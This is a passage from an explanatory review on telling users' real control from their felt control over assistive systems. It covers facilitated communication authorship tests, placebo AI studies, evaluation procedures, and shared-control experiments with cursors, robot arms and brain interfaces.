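The swaps were easier to miss because participants could no longer see the two answers side by side and had no personal stake in texts they had just read for the first time. In an earlier study of moral attitudes that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes. Some of Wu's participants may have noticed more than they reported. Overall, 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine people who had not flagged any swaps described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

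Participants who missed a swap may still have had a preference, because someone can prefer one answer for good reasons and then forget which of two similar texts it was. Some of them wrote justifications that fitted the answer they had originally chosen instead of the one on the page, so they evidently remembered something about it. Others may have had almost no preference. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance, which suggests that many of the choices were close.

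An evaluator can separate these possibilities by showing some pairs twice without a swap. If people pick the same answer 95% of the time but miss most swaps, they have preferences and fail to notice when someone violates them. If they pick the same answer only 55% of the time, they had little preference to violate. The repeats should come before any swap of the same pair, because a swap can change what people want. Wu cites studies in which people kept a switched preference for a face in later choices, and in which secretly reversing people's answers about politics changed how they intended to vote.

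In tests of an assistant, a user's approval of a finished draft is weak evidence that it matches her request, because she may not notice a mismatch. Some of the people who sent a suspension letter in the investment experiment may have missed one. Keeping the original request on the screen beside the draft would make mismatches easier to notice.

### Mistaking help for ability

People can also get the result they want but misjudge how much of the work was theirs. *Harder Than You Think* reports eight experiments, with 2,440 online participants, on when people fail to realise how much they rely on outside help in tasks involving general knowledge, memory for events and problem solving. People judged their own ability more accurately when the help came after a delay, or when they had to actively choose to receive it.

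Both remedies are easy to build into an assistant. A writing tool could wait until the user has tried a sentence herself, or offer suggestions only when she presses a key. But people rate their control lower when there is a delay between their action and its effect, so it would be better to delay the offer of help than the assistant's response after she accepts it.

An evaluator can measure this error by asking people how well they would do alone and then testing them alone. If the woman with the joystick predicts that she would hit her target 90% of the time without the assistant that filters out her errors, but hits it only 75% of the time, she has overestimated her skill by 15 percentage points. She may be badly prepared for a day when the assistant isn't available, but she isn't wrong about her control while it is running, since the cursor does go where she wants.

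## Designing an experiment that separates the two

Researchers faced nearly the same problem in the early 1990s, when they tried to find out who was writing in facilitated communication. In this technique, a helper supports the hand or arm of a person who speaks little or not at all while that person points to letters on a keyboard. People who had never said a word seemed to type whole sentences, and the helpers believed that the people they supported were writing them. Researchers couldn't tell who was typing by watching, because two hands moved together, or by asking, because the answer came through the same keyboard.

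### Finding out who was typing

Researchers settled the question by controlling what each person knew. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website critical of facilitated communication, describes a 1993 study by Wheeler and colleagues at a centre in Schenectady, New York. The researchers expected to confirm that the typing was genuine. They tested twelve people with autism and nine helpers, and on some trials they used a screen to show the helper and the person typing different pictures. Pairs typed the right word only when the helper had seen the same picture as the person typing.

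Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in facilitated communication*, tested all 11 children who regularly used facilitated communication in two Finnish schools, so nobody could object that they had picked unsuitable cases. The schools chose their most successful helpers. Because supporters of the technique had complained that experiments were unnatural, the researchers hid the pictures or asked helpers to close their eyes instead of using screens. When the helper knew the answer, the typed answer was right in 81 of 100 trials. When the helper didn't, it was right or partly right in 3 of 190. The difficulty of the task can't explain this gap, because with almost the same everyday objects, the children scored 2% when only they could see the object and 83% when the helper could see it too.

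In one task, each child saw a car, a train, a cup or a glass, while the helper had a sheet with four different pictures. All 34 answers were wrong, and 13 described something that appeared only on the helper's sheet, such as a person standing at a bus stop. In another task, the researchers turned the keyboard face down while the helper's eyes were closed. Two children turned it back over, and the others kept tapping the blank surface.

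Without help, eight of the ten children who tried pointed correctly to all ten pictures in a set. Help reduced one girl's control. When shown a teddy bear eating honey, she typed nonsense with her helper but "Teddyeats honey" by herself.

A 2014 systematic review, *Facilitated communication and authorship*, considered only experimental evidence of who wrote the messages and concluded that the helpers did. Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, found no later experiments on authorship. Some researchers still look for a contribution from the disabled person. Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021), in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, used movement sensors in a case report, and *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* found traces of both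 people's style in the texts. But the style analysis can't show who supplied the content, because someone can affect the style of a message without deciding what it says. The issue still matters because a similar technique, assisted spelling, has a following. Allen (2026), in *MAHA’s treatments for autism*, reports on a campaign for US government agencies to pay for training in it, although leading professional organisations don't believe it works. The Star's *The assisted spelling technique* (2026) also describes scientists as unconvinced.

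The helpers seem to have been sincere. *Clever Hands*, by Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, shows how sincere helpers can misjudge their own influence. It used the set-up described earlier, in which students pressed keys for a partner who heard no questions. In one experiment, 66 students first watched a video that either promoted facilitated communication or debunked it. The video made no difference to how often they answered easy questions correctly (82% on average), but students who saw the favourable video credited their partner with 41% of the influence, compared with 24% among those who saw the critical one. Their beliefs changed how much control they felt but not how much they had. Even 24% was too high, though some of it may be ordinary imprecision.

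An AI assistant can have the same advantage as a helper who has seen the picture. If an evaluator randomly assigns a target to the woman with the joystick, but the assistant can read the file containing the assignment, it could reach the target without using her movements, and ΔP would still be high. Random assignment therefore works only if the assistant can learn the goal only from the person. An evaluator can also copy the different-pictures trials by planting a false clue, such as a calendar entry suggesting that a user will accept an invitation when her card tells her to decline.

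### The procedure in order

1. The woman draws a card that says "left" or "right" before the assistant starts, and only she sees it. This stops an assistant from scoring well by predicting her habits, or by creating a wish and then fulfilling it. The drawback is that people care less about assigned goals. If their real wishes matter, they can write them down and seal them before any help appears, but then an assistant that predicts them well can again look like one that obeys them.

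2. A random schedule decides which assistant runs when. Otherwise, practice or tiredness can look like an effect of the assistant. Changing assistants at every attempt gives her no chance to learn how each one behaves, so blocks of 20 or 30 attempts are usually better, even though her experience in one block may affect her ratings in the next.

3. Some blocks have no assistant, and some have a sham. Unaided blocks show what she can do anyway. In a placebo block, she hears that an assistant is running but actually steers alone, so any difference from the unaided blocks comes from what she believes. In a sham-control block, her input has no effect but appears to have one. Assistant B, which always sends the cursor left, would serve if it let the cursor follow her hand for the first centimetre. These blocks take up a large part of the session, and both kinds of sham require deception.

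4. The evaluator adjusts the assistants until they succeed equally often. Without this step, a difference in ratings could reflect success alone. It usually means weakening the better assistant, so the full-strength version needs blocks of its own.

5. She rates her control before seeing the result on some attempts and after seeing it on others, with chance deciding which. For the early ratings, a cover hides the targets just before the cursor arrives. Those ratings can't include credit for a success she hasn't seen, and the difference between early and late ratings shows how much the result adds. Hiding the end of the movement also removes evidence that she would normally use, so the early ratings may be less accurate.

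6. On a few attempts, the evaluator inserts a known error, such as sending the cursor to the wrong target or changing "accept" to "decline" in a draft. If she doesn't notice, her high ratings can't come from checking the results. Planted errors reduce her trust in the assistant, so they should be rare, and the evaluator must leave those attempts out of the success rates and ΔP.

7. She repeats the unaided test at the end. If she now hits her target 80% of the time alone, up from 75%, practice may explain some of the improvement that seemed to come from the assistant. A lower score could mean that she has come to depend on the assistant or is just tired, and separating those explanations takes a second group that never uses it.

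Removing only part of the assistance can also help. *Controlled Studies*, an annotated list on the same critical website, describes an experiment that replaced the human helper with a mechanical hand support. The device gave physical support but could not supply answers, and none of the six participants could type with it.

### Two assistants that succeed equally often

At full strength, assistant A succeeds 95% of the time and B 80%. The evaluator has to weaken A to match B, because no assistant that ignores the woman's aim can do better than 80% when she wants the left target on 80% of attempts. The weakened A corrects fewer of her errors and hits each target 80% of the time. The pack of cards must have four "left" cards for every "right" one, because with equal numbers B would succeed only half the time and no longer match A.

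The ratings in the last three rows are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100. In every column except "Alone", she is told that an assistant is running.

| In 100 attempts | Alone | Placebo | Weakened A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits when she aims left (80 attempts) | 60 | 60 | 64 | 80 |
| Hits when she aims right (20 attempts) | 15 | 15 | 16 | 0 |
| Overall success | 75% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Contingency (ΔP) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
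| Invented ratings that follow control | 55 | 55 | 64 | 10 |
| Invented ratings that follow success | 69 | 69 | 72 | 72 |
| Invented ratings that follow neither | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A and B match only in overall success rate. With two targets, ΔP equals the success rate for left plus the success rate for right, minus 1. If A and B matched on each target separately, they would have the same ΔP, and the experiment needs them to differ.

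If a user's ratings follow her real control, she can tell A from B even though both assistants succeed equally often. The evaluator could then use ratings to detect large differences in control between similar assistants. Smaller differences, such as 55 versus 64, might not show up in a real study.

A participant whose ratings follow success might answer 85 after every hit and 20 after every miss. She gives both A and B an average of 72, so an evaluator can't tell from her ratings which of them obeys her, and would approve B by relying on them.

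In the last row, her ratings rise by 20 points whenever she thinks an assistant is running, which suggests that they reflect her expectations. If all four ratings were the same, the more likely explanation would be that the question doesn't work for her. The evaluator could check this by adding a condition in which she has full control, such as choosing the target by pressing one of two large buttons.

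Real ratings will probably combine these influences, but subtracting one rating from another can help separate them. The rating for A minus the rating for B estimates the effect of control when success is equal. The placebo rating minus the unaided rating estimates the effect of believing that an assistant is running. Ratings after hits minus ratings after misses, for the same assistant and target, estimate the effect of success. The difference between A and B will also include the effect of anything else that differs between them, such as how smoothly the cursor moves, so the evaluator should match those features as closely as possible.

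### Believing that an AI is helping

Experiments with sham AI systems show why the placebo condition is necessary. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people that an AI was watching them through a webcam and adjusting the difficulty of word puzzles to their stress, but nothing adjusted the puzzles. In the main comparison, 75 people solved puzzles with and without the supposed AI. They expected to solve about 24 out of 40 with it and 21 without. They solved 61% in both conditions, but still rated the supposed AI better afterwards. In an earlier experiment with different groups, the webcam story did not significantly raise ratings, though a simpler story that the AI adapted to errors did.

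Other studies disagree about how far the effect extends. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) found that people worked faster and better with a sham AI, even when they had been told it would make them worse. The task was pairing letters on a screen, and an online replication gave similar results, according to FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*. But in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), an AI label on a computer mouse raised people's expectations without improving their measured performance or their own ratings of it, possibly because they already knew how a mouse feels.

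These studies measured performance and opinions of it, so they don't show how much an AI label affects felt control. Kosch and colleagues cite the nearest evidence, a study by Vaccaro and colleagues in which settings for a social media feed made people feel more in control even though the settings did nothing.

An evaluator should give every condition a neutral name, such as "mode 1" and "mode 2", and ask participants what they expect before they start. Telling them that the assistant may be poor isn't enough, given the letter-pairing results. Placebo controls seem to be rare in this field. Kosch and colleagues searched a large computing library and found 27 relevant papers that discussed placebos, only four of which used a sham system as a control.

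### Other ways the test can fail

If every card says "left", B never misses and looks like the better assistant. The same thing happens when a study asks every participant to book the cheapest flight and the assistant would have chosen that flight anyway. In some trials of the Finnish study, child and helper had both read the same word. The typed answer contained that word 64% of the time, but we can't tell from those trials alone which of them supplied it.

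The experiment also has to include enough attempts at the rarer goal. In ten attempts with B, the woman aims right about twice and misses both times. After only two misses, her success rate on the right could still be as high as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. Twenty misses in a row would lower that limit to 14%. One solution is to use the 4:1 pack when comparing ratings and to measure ΔP in separate blocks with equal numbers of cards for each target, as long as the assistant doesn't learn how often she wants each one.

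Instructions can give away the study's purpose. If the woman hears that the study is about whether the assistant obeys her, she may deliberately steer the wrong way to test it, or give low ratings so as not to seem gullible. The experimenter can instead say, "We are comparing several settings," which is true and reveals less. It also helps to ask her afterwards what she thought the study was about and to check that she understood the instructions. In Kosch and colleagues' second experiment, 19 of the 100 people failed questions about the instructions.

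Some studies ask people what they wanted only after they have seen the result. By then, as in the investment experiment, it is hard to rule out that they changed their minds. A goal reported afterwards can show whether someone is content with the outcome, but it can't replace a record of the goal made before the assistant began helping.

### Deception and debriefing

Placebo and sham-control conditions mislead people, so an ethics board should approve them in advance. Kosch and colleagues had this approval, told participants the truth at the end and let them withdraw their data. Researchers can be more open by telling the user at the start that some assistants may not respond to her and that she will find out later which ones. This may make her suspicious of every assistant, including those that do respond, but the openness seems worth the loss of precision for people who rely on such a device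 every day. Nobody should test sham control on a moving wheelchair or anything else that could hurt the user, and a simulation will often do instead.

Consent is harder to obtain when a person communicates through the system under test. In Schenectady, participants gave their consent by typing with their helpers. The researchers were testing whose words those were, so they also got permission from parents, guardians or a committee. The same precaution makes sense for someone who speaks through a brain interface or a program that predicts words.

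The results can also be distressing. The helpers in Schenectady were devastated to learn that they had been writing the messages. In Finland, the researchers excused one child from most of the tests because the messages meant a lot to her mother and school staff worried about the effect on the mother. The decision, which the mother took part in, was considerate towards her, but the one test her daughter had completed already indicated that the helper was the author, and the child had the most to lose if people went on believing otherwise.

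Leaving such a system untested can do more harm. *Controlled Studies* describes a case in which two helpers typed allegations of sexual abuse, and a father had to leave home and have no contact with his son for six months. In tests, the typing was accurate only when the helpers knew the answers.

A debriefing should tell the woman which blocks were shams and show her success rates with and without help. If the evaluator switched any of her choices or drafts, she should see the originals, because a preference created by the switch can last. She may also need time to talk about the results, especially if she has used the assistant for years and has just learned that it was ignoring her input.

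### What to report

A report needs at least the following for readers to judge whether the assistant gave people control or only made them feel in control.

- The possible goals, how often each came up, and whether chance or the participant chose them
- When the evaluator recorded each goal, and what the assistant could have known about it from other sources
- The number of attempts and the success rate for every goal in every condition, including unaided and sham conditions
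- ΔP for each outcome, with a confidence interval
- How closely the assistants matched in success, speed and feel, and what the evaluator changed to match them
- What participants heard about each assistant, including any use of the word "AI", and what they expected from it
- The exact wording of the control questions, and whether participants answered before or after seeing the result
- Ratings for each goal, with hits and misses shown separately
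- How many planted errors there were, and how many participants noticed
- Unaided performance before and after using the assistant
- How many people the evaluator excluded and why, and how many guessed the purpose
- Any deception, how the debriefing handled it, and how many people withdrew their data

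## Findings on assisted movement with cursors, vehicles, robot arms and brain interfaces

In some experiments on assisted movement, people felt more in control when a computer helped them, and in others they felt less. Few researchers also measured real control, but you can often tell from an experiment's design how much the participants had.

### A dot that ignored wrong key presses

In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, 17 students steered a dot into a square in one corner of a screen. The dot moved in a straight line, and each brief press of the left or right key turned it by 10 degrees. The turn came 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds after the press, and the longer delays made the dot hard to steer. In half of the 60 trials, every press took effect. In the other half, the computer ignored presses that would have turned the dot away from the square if the dot was already heading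 within 90 degrees of it. After each trial, the students rated their control over the dot from 1 to 9.

The computer ignored 31.5% of key presses at the shortest delay (100 milliseconds), 43.5% at the middle one and 50.4% at the longest. At the two longer delays, the dot reached the square sooner with this help, and the students rated their control higher than when the computer obeyed every press. At the shortest delay, the help made no detectable difference to speed or ratings. Only one student noticed that the computer often ignored key presses when the dot was heading for the square.

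The paper concludes that actual control fell by about 42%, the average share of presses that were ignored. That is a fair measure of the students' control over the dot's movement, but not of their control over whether it reached the square. The dot still needed their helpful presses, and a student who kept overshooting because of the delay may have gained control over the outcome. So the higher ratings weren't necessarily mistaken.

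A statistical model in the paper links the help to the ratings only through better performance. This fits the idea that people infer control from success, though the experiment didn't vary success separately from the help. Success also didn't fully explain the ratings, because students with help at 400 milliseconds did about as well as without help at 100 milliseconds but rated their control lower.

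*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes a later experiment by Inoue and colleagues (2017) in which felt control rose even though the participants knew that a computer was assisting them.

### How much help people accept as their own work

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied how much a computer helped participants with a joystick task. Participants tried to keep a thin cursor in the middle of a white bar that slid from side to side and changed width. The computer reduced the cursor's distance from the middle by a fixed percentage, which amounts to the blending rule with different values of α. Nobody told the participants about the help. Each of the two experiments had 30 participants, who rated their control and performance from 1 to 7 after every trial.

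| Computer's share | Rated performance, compared with steering alone | Rated control, compared with steering alone |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | Higher | No significant difference |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | Higher | No significant difference |
| 95% | Higher | Lower |
| 100% | Higher | Lower |

Ueda and colleagues' results show a boost in felt control only at 33% automation. From 66% to 90%, the ratings did not differ significantly from those for steering alone, which doesn't prove that they were the same. The results therefore don't fully support their conclusion that automation boosted felt control until it exceeded 90%.

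Real control over the cursor's position fell steadily as the computer's share rose. When that share was 90%, a push on the joystick that would have moved an unassisted cursor 100 pixels moved it 10. Someone trying to follow the edge of the bar, 500 pixels from the middle, would have got the cursor only 50 pixels from the middle. Nobody in the experiment had any reason to try this, and people with a tenth of the usual influence over the cursor rated their control about as highly as people with full influence.

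Like the students who pressed the space bar on nearly every trial, these participants never saw what happened when they did nothing. The cursor was invisible for the first five seconds, so that they wouldn't see it start to move on its own, and it vanished whenever they stopped moving it for more than a second.

Ueda and colleagues suggest that leaving operators a small contribution may be enough to preserve their sense of agency while getting the best performance. This is sensible advice for designers who want people to feel in control, but it also gives evaluators a reason not to treat that feeling as evidence of control.

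### Help that made people feel less in control

Collier and colleagues got the opposite result with a robot arm. Each of 24 people used a joystick to guide the arm to a small can, at α values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. After each attempt, they answered four questions adapted from a study in which two people shared control of one virtual arm. These included whether the arm had moved as if obeying their will and whether they felt they were causing the movement. Their agreement fell on all four questions as α rose.

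The arm also took a shorter path at higher α, so felt control and path length were positively correlated (r = 0.52). Collier and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between felt control and performance. The correlation doesn't establish that better performance lowers felt control, because α changed both. It was also calculated as if the 120 observations were independent, although each person supplied five.

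These participants knew a lot about the assistance. They had practised with a dial that set α, seen a diagram of how the arm combined the two commands, and watched the current level on a monitor. During the test they did the grasps in pairs, without the dial, and said which grasp in each pair had more assistance before they answered the questions about control. Most could tell the levels apart when α differed by 0.2 or more. Someone who has just decided that the robot contributed most of the movement will probably rate her own control lower, however the movement felt.

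Felt control also fell in studies of flying and driving. Ueda and colleagues describe a flight simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues (2012) in which participants changed course to avoid another aircraft. They chose a heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. The experimenters automated the choice, then the choice and the setting, and finally all three steps, so participants only watched. The more steps the machine took over, the less participants felt that they had avoided the collision themselves. According to Wen and colleagues, intentional binding weakened too. They also describe a driving simulator study in which software corrected the steering only when the car was leaving the road. Drivers still felt less control than when they drove unaided. Wen and colleagues think the drivers could easily detect the corrections.

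### The disagreement angle

Collier and colleagues suggest a way to estimate part of felt control without asking questions. They measure the angle between the direction in which the user pushes and the direction in which the arm goes:

θ = arctan2(|a_output × a_user|, a_output · a_user)

The first term in the brackets is the length of the cross product of the two commands, which is large when they are at right angles. The second is their dot product, which is large when they point the same way. If the user pushes straight ahead and the robot pulls equally hard to the left, the arm veers 18 degrees from her push at α = 0.25, 45 degrees at 0.5 and 90 degrees at 1. If the robot also pulls straight ahead, the angle is zero at every value of α.

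In the data, larger angles went with lower ratings, as the comparator model would predict. The angle is also easy to calculate while the arm is moving, so a robot could in principle reduce its help when the angle gets too large.

The angle is a poor measure of real control. The pointer that always slides to Send produces an angle of zero whenever the woman wants Send, even though she can't move it anywhere else. If her hand shakes 30 degrees off course and the assistant corrects the movement, the angle is 30 degrees while the pointer still goes exactly where she wants. The angle is more useful when an evaluator assigns the goals. If it is small when she aims for Send and large when she aims for Cancel, the assistant is probably steering toward Send regardless of her goal.

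### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the help did | What people knew about it | Felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* | Ignored wrong key presses | Almost nobody noticed | Rose when steering was hard |
| Inoue and colleagues | Improved performance in a similar task | They knew | Rose |
| Ueda and colleagues | Pulled the cursor towards the middle of the bar | Nobody told them | Rose at 33%, fell at 95% and above |
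| Collier and colleagues | Pulled the arm along a straight line | They had trained with it | Fell |
| Driving simulator | Steered when the car was leaving the road | They probably noticed | Fell |
| Berberian and colleagues | Took over whole steps | They could see it | Fell |

Noticing a particular correction may matter more than knowing that help exists. That knowledge can't be the only difference, because the participants in Inoue's experiment had it and still felt more control. A driver who feels the wheel turn against her hands can tell when she lost control, whereas a student whose key press did nothing, in a game where every press took effect late, could easily have blamed the delay.

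Corrections are easier to notice when they oppose the person's command. The computer in the dot experiment only blocked presses, and most of those were mistakes by the student's own standards. Collier's robot arm followed a straight line to the can, so anyone who preferred a different route saw it depart from their joystick input. Wen and colleagues describe a study of two kinds of help with a remotely operated construction machine. When the machine blended an ideal path with the operator's own, felt control stayed close to its level under manual operation. When it steered toward the goal instead, felt control fell sharply. They also report that sharing a cursor with a partner lowered felt control, but that a cooperative and predictable partner raised it, even when the cursor's movements were uncorrelated with the person's own joystick.

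People also need something to do to feel in control. The vanishing cursor ensured that participants in the dot and bar experiments steered throughout. In the flight simulator, automation removed the steps one by one, and the lower ratings at full automation were correct.

Some of the remaining difference is probably due to how easily people could see success. With a 700-millisecond delay, a student could see the dot miss the square and go round again, so the improvement from help was obvious. A shorter path to a can is much less noticeable, and people who would have reached the can anyway had little extra success to take credit for.

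These experiments suggest that people feel more in control when the assistant helps them with something they are struggling to do, without visibly opposing them, and less in control when it overrules them or leaves them idle. This is still a guess, because the experiments also differed in their devices and questions. Researchers could test it by using one robot arm at a fixed α and separately varying the difficulty of the task and how closely the robot's route matches the user's.

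### Tasks with only one goal

None of the experiments in the table can show whether felt control follows real control over the outcome, because the machine never had to learn the goal from the participant. Collier's participants reached for the same can every time they rated their control. Ueda's participants always tracked the middle of the bar, and the pilots always had to avoid the other aircraft.

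In the dot experiment, the square could appear in any of four corners, but the program had placed it and had its location, just as some helpers in facilitated communication had seen the picture that their partner was supposed to name. If a student had wanted to send the dot to a different corner, the computer would still have acted only on presses that turned the dot further towards the square whenever it was already heading roughly that way. She could influence whether and when the dot reached the square, but had little control over where else it went.

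The experiment would be much more informative if the researchers showed a square in every corner and gave each student a secret card naming one of the squares.

### A flash that made people feel in control

An object's response to a person's action can raise felt control even when the response has nothing to do with the task. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), people pressed a key to brake a moving circle so that it would stop near a goal. They knew that on some trials the computer would stop the circle whatever they did, but not which trials. The computer did this on 90 of the 105 trials in each block, and on half of those 90 the circle flashed white when they pressed the key.

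The 24 participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they felt they had stopped the circle themselves. On the automatic trials, they averaged 6.08 when the circle flashed at their key press and 5.82 when it didn't. A flash at a random moment lowered the average from 5.91 to 5.54, so the increase wasn't just due to the flash catching their attention. In a second experiment with 24 new people, a flash at the key press raised the average from 5.07 to 5.51. When a white square appeared above the circle instead, the increase was smaller and not significant.

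These increases are small. The ratings without any flash are more worrying, because people rated themselves above 5 out of 10 even when their key press did nothing. On the few trials when it did stop the circle, their average rating in the first experiment was 6.8, only about a point higher.

In a third experiment, every press worked, and the participants knew it. The flash made no difference, but delay did. When the brake took half a second to respond, the average rating without a flash was 4.11. So people who had stopped the circle rated their control lower than people in the earlier experiments who had not. The comparison isn't exact, because the groups had different instructions and the slow brake also made people less accurate. Still, the results are an example of how ratings can favour the device that gives less control.

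Nakashima and Kumada also found that the flash tended to help people more when automation had lowered their ratings more (r = 0.43), and suggest that it might suit people who feel left out. This correlation is hard to trust because they calculated both the loss from automation and the gain from the flash by subtracting the same rating from automatic trials without a flash. Someone who happened to give low ratings on those trials would show both a larger loss and a larger gain, even if the flash had no special effect on them.

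Researchers want to raise felt control partly so that operators stay alert enough to take over when a system fails. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which drivers took longer to brake in an emergency when using cruise control. However, none of the experiments with the dot, the bar and the circle tested whether people who felt more control would take over sooner when the automation failed. Nakashima and Kumada acknowledge that an illusion of control could make people careless. An operator who thinks her key press stopped a machine may also be slower to look for a working brake.

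### Brain interfaces

A brain interface turns recorded brain activity into commands for a cursor, a robot or the person's own muscles. Brain interfaces are useful for studying illusions of control because people who imagine a movement can't feel a limb carrying it out, so they have to rely largely on what they see.

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015), Evans, Gale and colleagues trained 15 healthy people to move a cursor by imagining clenching their left or right hand. An arrow showed them which hand to imagine. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity, and a decoder turned it into cursor movement. In some trials, the researchers delayed the cursor, reversed it or made it move at random. After every trial, the participants said whether they had felt as if they were controlling the cursor.

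Unlike the experiments with the dot and the bar, this one gave people two different goals, and its decoder had to infer the goal from their brain activity, so one can estimate contingency (ΔP) from the results. In the first group of eight people, the decoder chose the correct direction about 77% of the time. If it was equally accurate for both hands, ΔP for the cursor's direction at any moment was about 0.77 − 0.23, or 0.54.

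| How the cursor moved | Approximate ΔP | Trials with a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| As decoded, with no added delay | 0.54 | 84% |
| At random | 0 | 39% |
| Opposite to the decoded direction | −0.54 | 20% to 34%, depending on the delay |

On average, people felt most in control when they had the most control. But the cursor also went the right way more often in those trials, so the averages can't separate the effect of control from the effect of success. Evans and colleagues came closer to separating the two by looking at individual trials. When a random cursor happened to move in the right direction for most of a trial, people tended to say they had controlled it.

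People were as likely to say yes as no when the cursor went the right way about 62% of the time in normal trials, 65% in random trials and 68% in reversed trials. These figures are similar, so this rough comparison of equally successful trials shows little sign that people could tell a cursor they controlled from one they didn't. The decoder's accuracy on a trial explained less than 0.1% of the remaining variation in the answers. Because the researchers pooled trials from a small number of people, they could have missed a modest effect of real control.

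The average of 39% for the random cursor had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, so some participants rarely claimed control over it and others often did. All of them had passed a training test that required good control, and they had reason to expect the cursor to respond to them.

The participants couldn't compensate for the reversed cursor by aiming the opposite way, because the researchers had told them to keep imagining the hand the arrow indicated, even if the cursor moved the wrong way.

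### Interfaces that were not connected

*Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand* (Bashford and Mehring, 2016) used a fake brain interface. Thirty-six people wore an unconnected electrode cap and saw a virtual hand on the table between their own hands. The experimenters told them that the computer would recognise when they imagined the virtual hand closing, but the hand closed at random on 80% of the trials.

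Most participants agreed fairly strongly that they had controlled the hand, though seven of the 36 gave neutral or negative answers. In other trials, the experimenters told participants that the interface was off. Participants imagined the same movement and saw the same hand close, but the eight who answered the questions reported no control. The main difference was what they had been told about the interface, so the earlier feeling of control must have come largely from believing that it worked. The whole group also sweated less in the "off" trials when the virtual fingers suddenly appeared broken, which suggests that the hand felt less like part of their body.

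Bashford and Mehring asked participants to imagine the movement whenever it was the virtual hand's turn to move. If the researchers had told participants just once to watch the hand and imagine nothing, the participants could have discovered that their imagination did not control it, because the hand would still have had a four-in-five chance of closing.

Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, used sham trials to study the brain. They trained 30 healthy people to close a virtual hand by imagining the movement, and made sure that each of them could do it. In the main experiment, two thirds of the trials were shams, without the participants' knowledge. The rest used the real interface, to keep them believing that it worked. After each movement, participants rated their sense of agency from 1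 to 9.

In the sham trials, the ratings varied even though the interface ignored the participants' brain activity. High and low ratings were associated with different timing of alpha waves, a brain rhythm of roughly 8 to 13 cycles a second, in the half-second before the hand moved. Bertoni and colleagues found a similar pattern, at a slightly lower frequency, in a paralysed man with electrodes implanted in his brain. These correlations don't prove that the rhythm produces the feeling, but they suggest that some of the variation in felt control comes from the state of a person's brain before the movement. A difference between two ratings may therefore not reflect a difference between two assistants.

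The paralysed man also showed that an experienced user can detect some failures of control. His implant decoded which of four hand movements he was attempting, and electrical stimulation of his forearm carried it out. The researchers sometimes made his hand do the opposite of the decoded movement, showed him a virtual hand doing the opposite, or did both. When the real and virtual hands both matched his attempt, he nearly always said he had generated the movement, and when neither did, he nearly always denied it. When only one matched, his answers were mixed. He had more information than the people with the virtual hand, because he could still feel some of what his fingers were doing. But these trials don't show whether he would have noticed a machine that made the right movement without using his brain signals.

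An interface that gives users real control can also add sham successes. *Mine Works Better* (Ziadeh, Gulyas and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier work, including an experiment by Alimardani and colleagues in which people controlled a robot's hands. With a genuine success rate of 80%, people rated their control at 3.1 out of 7. When the experimenters added sham successes to bring the rate to 90%, the rating rose to 4.6. The added successes did not come from the users' brain activity, so people felt more control without gaining any.

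Trainers can have a good reason to give flattering feedback. Beginners get frustrated when an interface misses half their attempts, and may give up before they learn to use it. Ziadeh and colleagues cite a study by Barbero and Grosse-Wentrup in which flattering feedback helped people who were doing badly but made those who were doing well less accurate. A trainer who uses it should therefore measure how well people perform without it, and tell them afterwards which successes were their own.

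An interface's appearance can also influence how much control people feel. Ziadeh and colleagues had 22 people pop a virtual balloon by imagining a clenched fist. On screen, either a lifelike hand or a pair of blocks closed on the balloon. The interface worked about equally well in both versions, but people felt much more ownership of the hand than of the blocks. Those who felt more ownership also tended to feel more in control (r = 0.47), and the link remained after the researchers allowed for performance. An evaluator comparing two interfaces should therefore give them the same graphics.

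### Whose success is it with an AI copilot?

An AI copilot for a brain interface combines the user's decoded signals with other information, such as a camera image of the objects within reach, and helps complete the movement. This could greatly help a paralysed person whose decoded signals are too noisy to steer a robot arm precisely. It also makes the success rate hard to interpret, because the copilot may be able to predict where the arm should go before the user has done anything.

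Suppose a paralysed woman has four cups in front of her, and a card shows which one she should reach for. She gets the right cup in 40 attempts out of 100 without the copilot and in 80 with it. The copilot may have produced the extra 40 successes by reading her noisy signals better than the old decoder did, in which case she has gained control over which cup she gets. Or it may have used a cue that revealed the answer, such as a light that the experimenters switched on beside the correct cup.

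To test how much the copilot relies on the user's brain signals, an evaluator can secretly replace them on some attempts with signals recorded during a randomly chosen earlier attempt. If the copilot depends on her to choose the cup, it will get the right one about 25% of the time, which is chance. If it still succeeds 70% of the time, then most of the original 80% success rate didn't depend on what she wanted. The evaluator should use a simulated arm or empty cups, and tell her about the test afterwards.

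Any copilot would look good in a trial with only one cup on the table, because the arm can go straight to the cup as soon as it detects that the user wants something. Her signals only have to convey "go". She then controls whether and when she gets the cup, which may matter a lot to her, but the trial doesn't test whether she can choose between objects. To test her control over whether the arm moves, the evaluator needs to include attempts where the instruction on her card is to leave the cup alone.

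The question can't be answered from her ratings either, because she might well feel in control if the arm usually went where she intended, as the people with the random cursor did when it happened to go the right way. Having her rate the attempts with replaced signals would show whether she could tell that the signals weren't hers.

### What disabled users prefer

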